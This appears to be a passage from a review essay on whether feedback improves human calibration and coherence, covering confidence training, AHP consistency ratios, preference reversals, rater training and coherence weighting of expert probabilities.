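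The broader measure of calibration error fell on the hard slides after calibration feedback, but not significantly more than in the untrained group. Stone and Opel's two results tables also report slightly different changes in this measure and in the Brier score. The results for overconfidence and discrimination therefore support firmer conclusions.

### Moving the whole scale

After calibration feedback, the students' average confidence fell by about six percentage points on the hard slides and four on the easy ones. They had been overconfident by 19 points on the hard slides and four on the easy ones, so they needed a much larger correction on the hard slides. They remained overconfident on those and became slightly underconfident on the easy ones.

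They also remained poor at noticing which slides were hard. On the second test, their accuracy was 16 points higher on the easy slides than on the hard ones, but their confidence was only about four points higher. They had apparently learned that they were overconfident in general, but not which slides they were overconfident about.

The lecture instead raised students' confidence, by about 15 points on the hard slides and 14 on the easy ones. On the hard slides, accuracy rose by about as much, so students remained as overconfident as before. On the easy slides, accuracy rose by only seven points, so overconfidence grew. Stone and Opel think the lecturer's neat lists of features led students to expect to recognise most works. They consider this a reasonable mistake, because the students knew they had learned something but had no firm way to judge how much.

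In an earlier experiment that Stone and Opel describe, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained people to tell European handwriting from American. The trained group got 71% right, against 51% for an untrained group, and was also better calibrated. But Lichtenstein and Fischhoff did not think people had become better at judging their own confidence. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern known as the hard–easy effect. If training makes a hard task easier, accuracy can rise to match confidence that was too high. So calibration can improve because people know more, even if they are no better at putting their knowledge into numbers.

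Confidence can also rise when people learn almost nothing useful. In a 1965 study by Stuart Oskamp, psychologists and psychology students read more and more about a man called Joseph Kidd and answered difficult questions about him. At first, their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. As they read on, they became more confident but not much more accurate.

Telling people which of their answers were right can raise or lower their confidence, depending on how well they expected to do. Stone and Opel compare two experiments. In one, people answered five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who then saw the correct answers were slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while those who did not were overconfident. In the other, feedback on the answers to a vocabulary test increased overconfidence, presumably because it left people with too high an opinion of their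 performance. *Context, Feedback, and the Calibration and Resolution of Confidence in Perceptual Judgments* similarly reports that, in one experiment on visual judgements, feedback after each answer improved calibration when the task as a whole was hard and worsened it when the task was easy.

A study of professionals found the same kind of shift. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial online course of three to four hours. The course warns about overconfidence and includes repeated quizzes with feedback. It also teaches techniques such as imagining that an answer is wrong and looking for reasons why, and starting with very wide ranges when estimating a quantity.

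The tests before and after the course asked about the populations of large cities. In one part, the analysts judged whether statements comparing two cities were true and gave their confidence, from 50% to 100%. In the other, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. They were overconfident on the ranges before the course, making them too narrow, and their calibration on this part improved afterwards. But they were already underconfident on the true-or-false statements, and the course made them more so.

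Analysts who improved more on one part did not tend to improve more on the other, although one would expect them to if the course had taught a general skill of judging one's own knowledge. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made the analysts less confident. The study had no untrained comparison group, so taking the test twice may have contributed to the change. But a general fall in confidence, unlike a general improvement in self-knowledge, explains why one result got better and the other got worse.

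Kelly and Mandel cite an analysis of more than 2,000 forecasts by intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were underconfident. For analysts like these, training that lowers confidence would make forecasts less informative without correcting the underconfidence.

### Feedback after every answer

A graph or a course gives people a summary of their record. Feedback after every answer is more detailed, and might teach them what a right or wrong answer feels like. *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* (Haddara and Rahnev, 2022) tested this in two experiments with 518 people. They saw a grid of Xs and Os for half a second, said which letter was more common, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. About half of them then saw whether they had been right.

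In the first experiment, with 443 people and 330 grids each, feedback made no difference to how well people could tell the two kinds of grid apart. Both groups improved with practice at about the same rate. Feedback also made no difference to how well people's confidence ratings separated their right answers from their wrong ones, a form of discrimination. In the second experiment, the remaining 75 people practiced for seven days, with 500 grids a day, and feedback again showed no benefit for accuracy or discrimination.

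But feedback did affect people's habits. Some people lean towards answering "X" and others towards "O", and these leanings varied less among those who received feedback. Their average confidence also matched their ability better, with a correlation of 0.27, compared with almost none (0.006) among people without feedback. This is a modest improvement in how people reported their confidence, since those who had seen how often they were right could adjust it accordingly. These results do not show whether anyone was overconfident, because the confidence ratings from 1 to 4 did not stand for particular probabilities.

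The improvement disappeared as soon as the task changed. Everyone went on to judge, without feedback, whether a grid contained more red or more blue circles. This task was almost the same as the earlier one, but with colours instead of letters. The people who had earlier received feedback were no longer better than the others at matching their confidence to their ability, and they leaned towards one answer just as strongly. They kept only some of the speed they had gained.

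Feedback did improve discrimination in an older and much smaller experiment. In *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, Baranski and Petrusic (1994) asked 20 students which of two short lines was nearer to, or farther from, a central marker. Students who were told after each trial whether they were right scored 0.013 on discrimination, compared with 0.002 for students who were not told. Both groups answered about 74% to 75% of the trials correctly, and feedback had no significant effect on calibration.

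Without feedback, the students often gave low confidence ratings to comparisons they found easy, so many of the answers they rated low were correct. The ratings of students who received feedback better separated correct answers from incorrect ones. A general shift in confidence alone would not produce this improvement, because raising or lowering every rating by the same amount would leave the separation unchanged.

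Still, the experiment does not show that feedback gave the students knowledge they could use elsewhere. They saw the same six pairs of distances repeatedly over 384 trials, with feedback each time, so they may have learned which pairs tended to mislead them. The experiment did not test them on new material. Haddara and Rahnev's null result also comes from a far larger sample, but they used a different task and measure, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other.

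Sharp, Cutler and Penrod (1988), in *Performance feedback improves the resolution of confidence judgments*, report another exception. They gave people individual feedback on their performance in general-knowledge tests and found better discrimination but no better calibration. Stone and Opel suspect that the method produced this result. People had to think of the answers themselves, and the analysis left out the questions they did not answer, more than a third of the total, so there were few judgements per person. If the feedback made people anxious about being assessed, they may have raised their discrimination scores simply by using more distinct confidence levels. This explanation is plausible, but Stone and Opel did not test it.

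In a study of stock-price forecasts by Önkal and Muradoğlu (1995), calibration improved with each of three kinds of feedback: simple outcomes, outcomes laid out in the same format as the forecasts, and an overall score with detailed calibration information. "Skill" improved only with the last two. In forecasting, "skill" often means overall accuracy after allowing for how variable the outcomes were. By that definition, skill can rise through better calibration alone, so the result is not clear evidence that the forecasters knew more about share prices.

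### Can practice improve self-knowledge?

Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019) make the strongest claim that people can learn a general skill of judging their own answers, in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*. Over eight training sessions, 61 people each made 2,160 judgements about which of two images had brighter lines, rating their confidence from 1 to 4. A program adjusted the brightness to keep everyone near 75% correct. After every 27 judgements, one group received points for how well their confidence matched their accuracy, while a control group received points for the difficulty level they had reached.

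All participants took tests without feedback before and after the training. The group that received points for confidence improved its calibration score, and the control group did not. The improvement carried over to a memory test, in which people had to recognise words or shapes they had seen before. Other studies found much narrower carry-over.

However, much of the gain in the calibration score could come from people simply reporting higher confidence. The score was one minus the Brier score, with confidence ratings from 1 to 4 counted as probabilities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Someone who is right 75% of the time and always presses 2 scores about 0.64. If they always press 3 instead, they score about 0.81, even if they can't tell which of their answers are right. Carpenter and colleagues confirmed in a simulation that higher confidence alone raises the score. Average confidence did jump in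 the first training session and then stayed at about the same level.

This habit did not seem to explain a second result. After training, the confidence ratings also separated right answers from wrong ones better, relative to how well people did the task. In the researchers' simulation, a general rise in confidence made this measure worse. They concluded that people had become better at observing their own performance.

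Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *Metacognitive Improvement* and found that this second gain was also sudden. It appeared between the test before training and the first training session, with no significant improvement afterwards. Confidence was already much higher in the first five trials of that session than in the last five trials of the test. By then, people had received new instructions and done ten practice trials, but had not yet seen a score for a block of 27 judgements.

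Rouy and colleagues point to two changes between the first test and the training: people started to earn points, and the meaning of the scale changed. In the first test, the lowest rating meant "very low confidence", which most people would take to mean a guess, with a 50% chance of being right, since there were only two possible answers. During training, the points system treated it as certainty of being wrong. People are rarely certain that they have just made a mistake, so it made sense to stop using the lower ratings. They would then mostly be choosing between two ratings instead of four, which Rouy and colleagues argue is easier to do consistently. That could raise the second measure even if people were no better at telling when they were right. The memory test used the same four ratings, so a new habit of choosing higher ones could also have carried over to it.

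To test their explanation, Rouy and colleagues repeated the training with points in every session and a scale that always started at 50%. They found no improvement compared with the original control group. The data were about six times as likely if training had no effect as if it had one. Average confidence was as high as in the original training group. This suggests that the points mattered more than the change of scale, though Rouy and colleagues are cautious about comparing confidence across the two studies.

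Only 18 people remained in the analysis, because the researchers had decided in advance to stop as soon as the evidence was moderately strong in either direction. The result removes the best evidence that feedback on calibration teaches a general skill, but the sample is too small to show that nobody can learn to judge their own answers better. Another kind of practice might still work. *Cognitive training increases sensitivity to internal uncertainty during decision-making* reports that people became more sensitive to their internal uncertainty after three sessions of reproducing the direction of moving dots.

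### Better reporting or only a better score?

Lowering confidence on every answer can bring an overconfidence score to zero because the remaining errors cancel out. Suppose someone is 80% sure of every answer but gets 60% of hard questions and 80% of easy ones right. On a test with equal numbers of both, they average 70% correct, so their overconfidence score is 0.10. If they say 70% every time instead, the score falls to zero, but they are still ten points overconfident on the hard questions and are now ten points underconfident on the easy ones.

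The Brier score improves by 0.03 on the hard questions and gets worse by 0.01 on the easy ones, for an average gain of 0.01. The new answers are better reports on this mixture of questions, though far from perfect. On a test with only easy questions, they would be worse than the old ones.

In these experiments, feedback typically improves people's reporting in this crude way, but not their knowledge. Accuracy and discrimination rarely improve, and the exceptions are weak. Where people had been too confident, the gain is more than cosmetic. Stone and Opel's students stopped claiming certainty about hard slides they often got wrong, without a significant loss of discrimination, so they had not simply switched to answering 50%. But the benefit was probably small, because their Brier score on the hard slides did not improve significantly more than the untrained group's.

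Some other gains are closer to cosmetic. Rounding can lower a calibration error, and a habit of pressing higher buttons can raise a score that depends on how the experimenter interprets the buttons. In a study of confidence by Bornstein and Zickafoose, feedback about overconfidence made people less confident, which might have looked like success on its own, but it improved neither calibration nor discrimination.

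These limits may exist partly because feedback on a finished test doesn't change how people arrive at their confidence. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) investigated whether people become overconfident by looking for evidence that supports the answer they have chosen and disregarding evidence against it. Someone who does this can respond to a bad calibration graph by lowering their confidence in every answer by ten percentage points, while still weighing the evidence in the same one-sided way. The correction is too small for questions where this made them very overconfident and too large for questions where it didn't make them overconfident.

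Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) suggested in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced". The experiments support a narrower objection, that a correction learned from one set of questions may not suit another. Kelly and Mandel note that weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players, who all receive prompt feedback on their judgements, are very well calibrated. They face the same kinds of question repeatedly, so a correction based on past results is likely to suit the next case. Intelligence analysts rarely receive such feedback, and a correction they learned from a quiz about city populations may not suit the questions they face at work.

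## What do people do when shown contradictions in their own judgements?

Calibration feedback has to wait for results, but an interviewer can point out a contradiction as soon as someone gives answers that clash, even if the event in question is decades away. How much this helps depends on what the person does next. They may think about the question again, as Brown and Lindley's official did when his comparisons of death, impairment and sterility were inconsistent, or they may just change whichever number is easiest to change.

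### How interviewers handle an expert's contradictions

Governments and companies often need probabilities for things they have little data on, such as the yield of a tree species on a site where nobody has planted it. Many of them use expert elicitation, a structured interview in which a facilitator helps experts express what they know as probabilities. In *Uncertain Judgements*, O'Hagan, Buck and colleagues (2006) describe the aim as a probability distribution that properly represents the expert's knowledge. By this standard, an elicitation can succeed even if the expert turns out to be wrong.

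Experts contradict themselves easily when a question has several parts. In an example from Lindley and colleagues, a person puts their chance of dying from cancer at 35%, but also gives a 40% chance of getting cancer and a 70% chance of dying from it if they get it, which implies 28%. Savage observed that people who find such a contradiction tend to give up the opinions they feel less sure of, though he complained that he knew no way to make "sure" precise. Lindley and colleagues instead combine the 35% and the 28% into 31%, using the same method as in their energy crisis example. They considered asking people to resolve their own contradictions, but thought that a formula would draw attention to the information needed to resolve them well.

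Practical guides mostly recommend asking experts to reconsider their answers. SHELF is a package of documents, templates and software for eliciting probabilities from groups of experts. O'Hagan (2019), one of its developers, explains in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* how a facilitator uses it to challenge each answer. Experts first give a range they feel almost sure contains the true value, then imagine being told that the value lies just outside it. If they would believe this, the range is too narrow and they should widen it. Later, the software fits a curve to their answers, and the facilitator tells them what the curve implies so that they can revise anything that looks wrong.

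Some contradictions are hard to notice without help. To find out how three uncertain quantities are related, a SHELF facilitator can ask, for each pair, how likely both are to turn out above their middle estimates or both below. Suppose an expert says 85% for the first and second quantities, 85% for the second and third, and 60% for the first and third. Each answer sounds reasonable, but if the first two are right, the last has to be at least 70%. The first and third can land on opposite sides of their middle estimates only if one of the other pairs does too. Each of those pairs does so 15% of the time, which makes at most 30% in total. O'Hagan advises the facilitator to help the experts reconcile such answers, and admits that this is a challenge.

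In 2014, O'Hagan led a session with five experts on how the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over in the UK would change by 2035. The group agreed on three probabilities. They rejected the first curve fitted to these because it was too symmetrical. The next curve gave zero probability to a fall of more than 2%. O'Hagan pointed this out, but the experts thought they could ignore such a fall and kept the curve. They also kept a 20% probability for a rise of more than 4%, even though only one of them had given it less than 25% when answering alone. O'Hagan reports that they had reasons for this, but the written record does not include them.

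Nobody can yet check whether these revisions made the forecast better, and the same is true of many elicitations. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, knew of no experiment large enough to compare the leading methods properly. Some of the usual advice is based on evidence, and some is followed for practical reasons or has no support. For example, many practitioners ask experts for upper and lower bounds on a probability, hoping to improve the best estimate, which Hanea and colleagues call "a sensible but insufficiently tested intuition". The case for pointing out contradictions to experts is similar. It gives them a reason to think again, but we can rarely tell from these interviews whether they then know more about the subject.

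### A pass mark for consistency

Thomas Saaty's Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), one of the most popular methods for choosing between options on several criteria, includes a formal test for contradictions. Users compare the options two at a time and state how many times better one is than the other, on a scale from 1 to 9. The method turns these answers into priorities, which are percentages that add up to 100.

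If someone finds the train four times as good as the coach, and the coach twice as good as a taxi, the train should be eight times as good as a taxi. Suppose the person says that it is only twice as good. To measure the contradiction, AHP arranges the comparisons of *n* options in a square table and calculates a number called its largest eigenvalue, λ. This equals *n* if the answers are perfectly consistent and is larger if they are not. The consistency ratio is then

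CR = [(λ − n)/(n − 1)] / RI

Here RI is the average value of the expression in square brackets when someone fills in such tables at random. Saaty's figure for three options is 0.58. A ratio of 0 means perfect consistency, and a ratio of 1 means the answers are about as inconsistent as random ones. Users normally aim for a ratio below 0.1.

With three options, λ is 1 + *c* + 1/*c*, where *c* is the cube root of the factor by which the direct and indirect answers disagree. In the example this factor is 4 (eight divided by two), so *c* is about 1.59 and λ about 3.22. The ratio comes to 19%, which fails. Changing any one of the three answers can bring it to zero:

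| Answer changed | Train against coach | Coach against taxi | Train against taxi | Priorities (train, coach, taxi) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 2 | 58%, 23%, 18% | 19% |
| Train against taxi | 4 | 2 | 8 | 73%, 18%, 9% | 0 |
| Train against coach | 1 | 2 | 2 | 40%, 40%, 20% | 0 |
| Coach against taxi | 4 | 1/2 | 2 | 57%, 14%, 29% | 0 |

All three repairs pass perfectly, but they differ on whether the train is the clear favourite and whether the coach beats the taxi. AHP software often looks for the faulty answer by comparing each answer with the ratio of the resulting priorities. With only three options, all the answers are always equally far off by this measure, here by a factor of 1.59. With more options, one answer may stand out, but it could still be the one the person thought about most carefully.

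Some software also suggests corrections. BPMSG's *AHP Online Calculator* (2013) highlights the three most inconsistent answers and displays the value that would give the lowest ratio. Users can therefore improve their score by typing in the suggested number without reconsidering the options. They can also improve it without removing the contradiction. In the example, changing "twice as good as a taxi" to "four times" lowers the ratio to about 5%, although the other two answers still imply eight.

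In *Decision-making with the analytic hierarchy process* (2003), Saaty accepts that human judgement of intangible things is bound to be inconsistent, and argues only that becoming nearly consistent "with new information" could make the priorities more valid. A number displayed by the software gives people little new information about trains. Kazibudzki (2022), in *On Estimation of Priority Vectors Derived from Inconsistent Pairwise Comparison Matrices*, calls the link between consistent answers and good priorities a "purely heuristic assumption".

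Contradictory judgements may also be accurate. The help page *Inconsistency Ratio*, from the AHP software Comparion, gives the example of three sports teams where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Someone who reports these results accurately gets a bad ratio, and can only improve it by misreporting a match.

How a question is asked also affects consistency. In *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries*, Cavallo, Ishizaka and colleagues asked 120 architecture students to compare universities, each using one of four kinds of scale. Students who expressed preferences as differences were less consistent than those who used ratios or degrees between 0 and 1. The students came from the same department and answered about the same universities, so the gap probably reflects the scales rather than how much each group knew.

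### Does repairing a ranking improve it?

Linares (2009), in *Are inconsistent decisions better?*, tested whether automatically removing contradictions improves people's rankings. As Cavallo and colleagues describe the experiment, 18 graduate students ranked cars using AHP, and an algorithm then removed the inconsistencies and produced a new ranking. Most of the students said that the new ranking did not represent their preferences better. Linares concluded that the effort of removing contradictions may not be justified. The sample is small, and "not better" is a weaker finding than "worse", but the students were the best available judges of what they wanted.

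Linares suggested repeating the experiment with the students making the corrections, because an algorithm can't determine what people meant. Antoniades and Ishizaka (2014), in *Experimental Evaluation of the Effectiveness of an Interactive Inconsistency Correction*, did this with 31 people and two tasks. Participants compared five ways of travelling from Portsmouth to Gatwick airport for a weekend break, then compared how far five British cities are from Portsmouth. The second task has a correct answer, so it can be used to test whether the corrections made people's judgements more accurate as well as more consistent.

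If a participant's consistency ratio was below 10%, the task ended. Otherwise, the researchers pointed out the most inconsistent comparison and asked whether the participant wanted to revise it. Participants who declined saw the next most inconsistent one. The program recalculated the ratio after each revision, and the process continued until the ratio fell below 10% or the participant refused all further changes. This produced up to three different rankings: the original, the participant's revision, and one that a program had repaired. Participants then chose the ranking that best represented their views, without knowing where each had come from.

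On the travel task, 22 people revised at least one comparison and became more consistent. Nine of them preferred the revised ranking, seven the automatic one and six the original, which is about what random choice would produce. On the distance task, the original ranking was closest to the true distances for 20 of the 31 people, the revised ranking for nine and the automatic one for two. Antoniades and Ishizaka conclude that reducing inconsistency is not worth the effort.

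However, 13 of the 31 people revised nothing on the distance task, so their original and revised rankings were identical. If the researchers credited all 13 ties to the original ranking, it came closest in only seven of the 18 cases in which people made a change, against nine for the revised ranking and two for the automatic one. The paper's statistical test ignores this problem and compares the totals of 20, nine and two with an equal three-way split. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that people's own revisions made their rankings less accurate. The evidence against automatic repair is stronger, because the automatic ranking came closest in only two cases however one counts the ties.

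Of the 18 people who revised their distances, 13 thought the revised ranking represented their view best, and 5 chose the original. But the revised ranking was closest to the truth for at most 9 of the 18, so some people probably preferred a new ranking that was no more accurate. These figures need some caution because the paper is a rough conference text that mixes old and new wording. It also includes an earlier count of 12 to 4, which is just statistically significant, while 13 to 5 falls just short.

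The experiment also had no group that reconsidered randomly chosen comparisons, so it cannot separate the effect of seeing a contradiction from the effect of thinking again.

People seem ready to adopt rankings produced by a formal method. Cavallo and colleagues mention a 1990 study by Ralph Keeney and others in which people ranked options directly, worked through them with a formal method, and then gave a final ranking. In that final ranking, 80% changed their original order, mostly towards the one the method had produced. In a 2011 experiment by Alessio Ishizaka and others, people also took AHP's suggestions into account when they reworked their rankings. People may have changed their rankings because using the method reminded them of things they had overlooked, or because they trusted it more than their own judgement. Either would increase agreement between people and the method, so we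 can't tell from the agreement which happened.

### Making contradictions cost money

In the AHP experiments, people lost nothing by leaving a contradiction in place. Economists have studied what happens when contradictions cost people money, often using a pattern called preference reversal. Many people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize. But when they put a price on each bet, they give the second a higher price.

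Suppose someone prefers the safer bet but prices it at $4 and the long shot at $6. An experimenter can sell them the long shot for $6, let them swap it for the safer bet, and then buy that back for $4. The person ends up with no bet and $2 less. Economists call this riskless profit arbitrage, and the experimenter can repeat it for as long as the person's answers stay the same.

In *Rationality Spillovers* (2003), Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren used such trades as feedback. Preference reversals became less common, including in hypothetical decisions about environmental goods, where nobody was exploiting them. People mostly removed the contradiction by lowering the price they put on the long shot, rather than by changing which bet they chose.

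The price may have been the careless answer. People may set it by looking at the large prize without allowing enough for the small chance of winning, and losing money may make them notice this. But they could also change the price simply to stop losing money. In the example, they lose the difference between $6 and $4, and cutting the higher price to $4 or less ends the loss immediately. Someone could learn to do this without learning anything about how much they value the bets. Choosing the long shot from then on would be just as consistent and would also stop the losses.

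The spread to other decisions suggests that people learned a more general habit, perhaps of checking prices against choices, rather than only a trick for one set of trades. Such a habit protects people from exploitation, but the experiment has no outside standard for judging whether the new prices are closer to what people really want.

### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

The prices a person is willing to pay can be consistent with one another and still depend on something arbitrary. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students first wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars and said whether they would buy each product for that amount. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing they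 might actually have to buy something.

The digits had nothing to do with the products, but they strongly affected the prices students offered. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered about $16. But nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a rare wine than for an ordinary one. Their prices were sensible relative to one another while the general level was close to arbitrary, which is what the title refers to. The size of the effect is in doubt, because Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only very weak effects when they repeated this kind of experiment with ordinary goods in 2012.

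The probabilities people give can also depend on which question they see first. O'Hagan asked people on his training courses how likely it was that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and how likely that it had counted more than 2 million. About 90 people saw the 8 million question first, and about 90 saw the 2 million question first. Those who started with 8 million gave higher average probabilities to both questions. Coherence only requires that "more than 2 million" be at least as likely as "more than 8 million", so someone can pass this check with high probabilities or low ones.

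In another of O'Hagan's exercises, people divided their probability among ranges for the number of medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. One group had a single range for fewer than 60 medals and gave it 7.7% on average. The other group had that range split in two and gave the two parts 10.4% in total. O'Hagan warns that the sample was small, but an older experiment on reasons why a car might not start found the same tendency. In both versions of the medal question, a person's probabilities can add up to exactly 1, so checking the sum would not reveal the problem.

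This matters for feedback because people often repair a contradiction by fitting a new answer to an old one. *Re-examining informative prior elicitation* describes an earlier method in which experts had to revise any judgement that contradicted their earlier ones. If an irrelevant number influenced the first answer, this rule spreads the error to all the others, and the final set looks more trustworthy than the first answer alone. SHELF tries to reduce this risk by asking a different kind of question for the group's answer. O'Hagan explains that the experts would otherwise tend to negotiate a compromise between their earlier numbers instead of considering the question afresh.

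### Would people follow any rule?

People may also remove a contradiction because an experimenter pointed it out and they assume they should. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck tested this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). Participants first read several rules for making decisions and selected the ones they wanted their choices to obey. One was transitivity, which says that someone who chooses A over B and B over C should also choose A over C. Participants had a reason to select carefully, because a selected rule could be used to make a choice for them that affected their payment.

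Participants also saw control rules, which had a similar form to the standard rules but a contrary conclusion. Under the control for transitivity, for example, they would choose C over A. Most participants wanted to follow the standard rules, and they selected the control rules much less often. This suggests that they were not accepting whatever official-looking rule they read, because then they would have accepted both kinds about equally often.

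Participants then chose between lotteries, and many broke rules they had selected. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them the conflicts and let them change their choices, drop the rule or leave both as they were. Many revised their choices to fit the rule. Since they had earlier endorsed the rule and rejected its opposite, these revisions look more like correcting a mistake than obeying an instruction.

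The control rules don't remove all social pressure. A rule in favour of circular choices sounds odd, and participants may have guessed which rules an economist would approve of. Still, the design rules out the crudest explanation, which neither the AHP experiments nor the arbitrage experiments can do. It would be easy to adapt: AHP researchers could, for instance, highlight a consistent comparison, describe it as inconsistent, and count how many people change it.

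Even with good controls, a revised preference is better only by the person's own standards. When a judgement is about facts, researchers can also check whether the revision moved it closer to the truth. The largest body of such research comes from the workplace.

### Teaching raters to avoid suspicious patterns

Many organisations use supervisors' ratings to decide on pay, promotion and training. Supervisors usually rate each worker on several traits, and psychologists have long worried about two patterns in these ratings. Leniency is a tendency to rate nearly everyone favourably. Halo is a tendency to give one person similar marks on every trait, as if a good impression in one respect spread to the rest. Like a contradiction, either pattern can be seen in the marks without knowing how the workers performed. Unlike a consistency check, though, a halo check flags answers for agreeing too much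 rather than too little.

Rater error training teaches people about these patterns and tells them to avoid them. *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamoulis, 1990) traces it to the 1940s, when trainers explained the two errors and warned against them. Later versions added videotapes, practice and feedback. After this training, raters produced fewer of the patterns, and the reduction from one three-day workshop was still there six months later. Trainers assumed that the ratings had also become more accurate, but only three studies published before 1981 had checked.

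All three studies contradicted the assumption. In 1975, Walter Borman compared ratings before and after training with "true" scores for the same performances. Training significantly reduced halo but did not clearly change how well the ratings tracked the true scores. In 1979, Borman used a more elaborate workshop and again found no gain in accuracy. In John Bernardin and Earl Pence's 1980 study, training reduced accuracy in some cases.

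The usual explanation is that raters learn a new response set, a habit of answering in a certain way whatever the question. Warnings against leniency teach them to give lower marks, and warnings against halo teach them to vary their marks more. But some people really are good at most parts of their job, and a rater who avoids giving similar marks can't report that. Suppose a manager deserves 6 out of 7 for organisation, for rapport and for handling conflict. A rater gives 6, 6 and 5, which is off by a third of a point on average. After a warning about halo, the same rater gives 6, 4 and 7. These marks look more discriminating, but they are off by a full point on average.

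Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, tested the explanation against an alternative. She randomly assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training, both or neither, and then had them rate people on videotape. The accuracy training familiarised raters with the rating form and focused on the specific behaviour they would have to evaluate, not on patterns of marks.

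| Training | Effect on rating patterns | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Error training | Less halo, no change in leniency | None |
| Accuracy training | Less leniency | Higher |
| Both | – | Lower than with accuracy training alone |

In the last result, raters who had learned what to look for did worse if they had also learned which patterns to avoid, so the warnings did harm. Leniency fell among people trained to be accurate. A suspicious pattern such as leniency can therefore weaken as a by-product of better judgement, but training people to remove it directly did not make them judge better.

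### Teaching raters what good performance looks like

Psychologists later called this approach frame-of-reference training. Trainers define each trait, describe good, average and poor performance on it, let people practise, and explain which behaviour led to the correct mark. In Stone and Opel's terms, this is environmental feedback, because it contains information about what people are judging. Error training is closer to performance feedback, since it concerns only the marks.

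Pulakos (1984), in *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, shows how specific the benefit can be. She gave each of 144 students one of two rating forms. One form asked how well a manager had performed on each of five traits and gave examples of behaviour at every level. The other asked how many times the manager had done particular things. One training programme taught common standards for judging performance, and the other taught students to memorise and count the relevant behaviour. A control group spent the same hour and a half on an unrelated role-play exercise.

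Students in both programmes practised on two videotapes of managers talking to a difficult subordinate and heard the correct ratings. Pulakos then measured accuracy on six other tapes. On the form for rating how well managers had performed, students who had learned the standards were the most accurate, followed by those who had learned to count, and then by the control group. On the form for recording counts, only training in counting improved accuracy. Raters also agreed with one another more when their training matched their form.

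The students' gain looks like new knowledge, since they had received no feedback on the managers in the six test tapes. The kind of knowledge depends on the form. For the ratings, the true scores came from expert raters, so a student who learns those experts' standards for "motivating a subordinate" will score as more accurate even if other experts would have set different standards. The counts are closer to plain fact. Ten experts studied scripts of the tapes and recorded how often each manager showed each behaviour, and they agreed unanimously on 76% of the items. Students could not learn to count correctly just by giving lower or more varied marks, so the gain on this form is clearer evidence that training helped them to see more.

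Stamoulis also found that frame-of-reference training made ratings more accurate, including in how well they distinguished better workers from worse ones overall. The accuracy gains were not largest among raters whose own standards were unusual, although he had expected them to be because those raters had the most to learn. In *Rater Training for Performance Appraisal* (1994), David Woehr and Allen Huffcutt combined the results of many such experiments and found that frame-of-reference training raised accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations on average, more than any other type of training they examined. An updated analysis by Sylvia Roch and colleagues in 2012 put the gain at 0.50, which is still substantial.

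## When is coherence a sign of knowledge?

Warning raters about halo and leniency changed their marks but didn't make the marks more accurate. However, a pattern that is a poor target for training may still help identify the people who know more, as long as nobody has taught them to produce it.

Someone who knows that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon will be certain that it was Armstrong, that it was not Buzz Aldrin, and that it was one of the two. These answers are coherent because they are all correct. Someone who guesses each time might give Armstrong 50%, Aldrin 40% and "one of the two" only 60%, when the last figure should be 90%, the sum of the others. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) reviews evidence that coherence and accuracy go together in practice. For example, Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters, the most accurate 2%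 of participants in a large tournament on world politics, were also more coherent than other forecasters.

### Repairing and weighting probabilities

If coherent people tend to know more, anyone who combines several opinions could use this. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, imagines two flu experts who contradict themselves. Amira gives a 50% chance that the next pandemic will occur in a certain year and a 10% chance that it will not. Benito gives 20% and 60%. The method that Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) use in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* would combine their answers as follows:

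1. Move each expert to the nearest coherent answers. Amira's add up to 60%, so she gets another 20 points on each, which makes 70% and 30%. Benito's add up to 80%, so he gets 10 points on each, which makes 30% and 70%.
2. Measure how far each expert moved, *d*. This is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is 0.28 for Amira and 0.14 for Benito.
3. Give each expert a weight of *e*^(−5*d*). Amira gets 0.24 and Benito 0.49, while a perfectly coherent expert would get 1.
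4. Average the repaired answers using these weights. The chance of a pandemic in that year comes to 43%, compared with 50% if both experts counted equally.

Step 1 is coherentising, and steps 2 to 4 are coherence weighting. The 5 in the formula is a choice. A value of 0 would give everyone equal weight, and a very large value would give nearly all the weight to the most coherent person.

De Finetti's result guarantees that coherentising improves an incoherent expert's Brier score, even if the expert knows nothing. Weighting has no such guarantee. If the pandemic does come that year, 43% is a worse forecast than 50%. Weighting relies on the assumption that Benito's answers needing less repair is a sign that he knows more about flu, and only experiments can show whether that assumption is sound.

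### Coherent students and quiz questions

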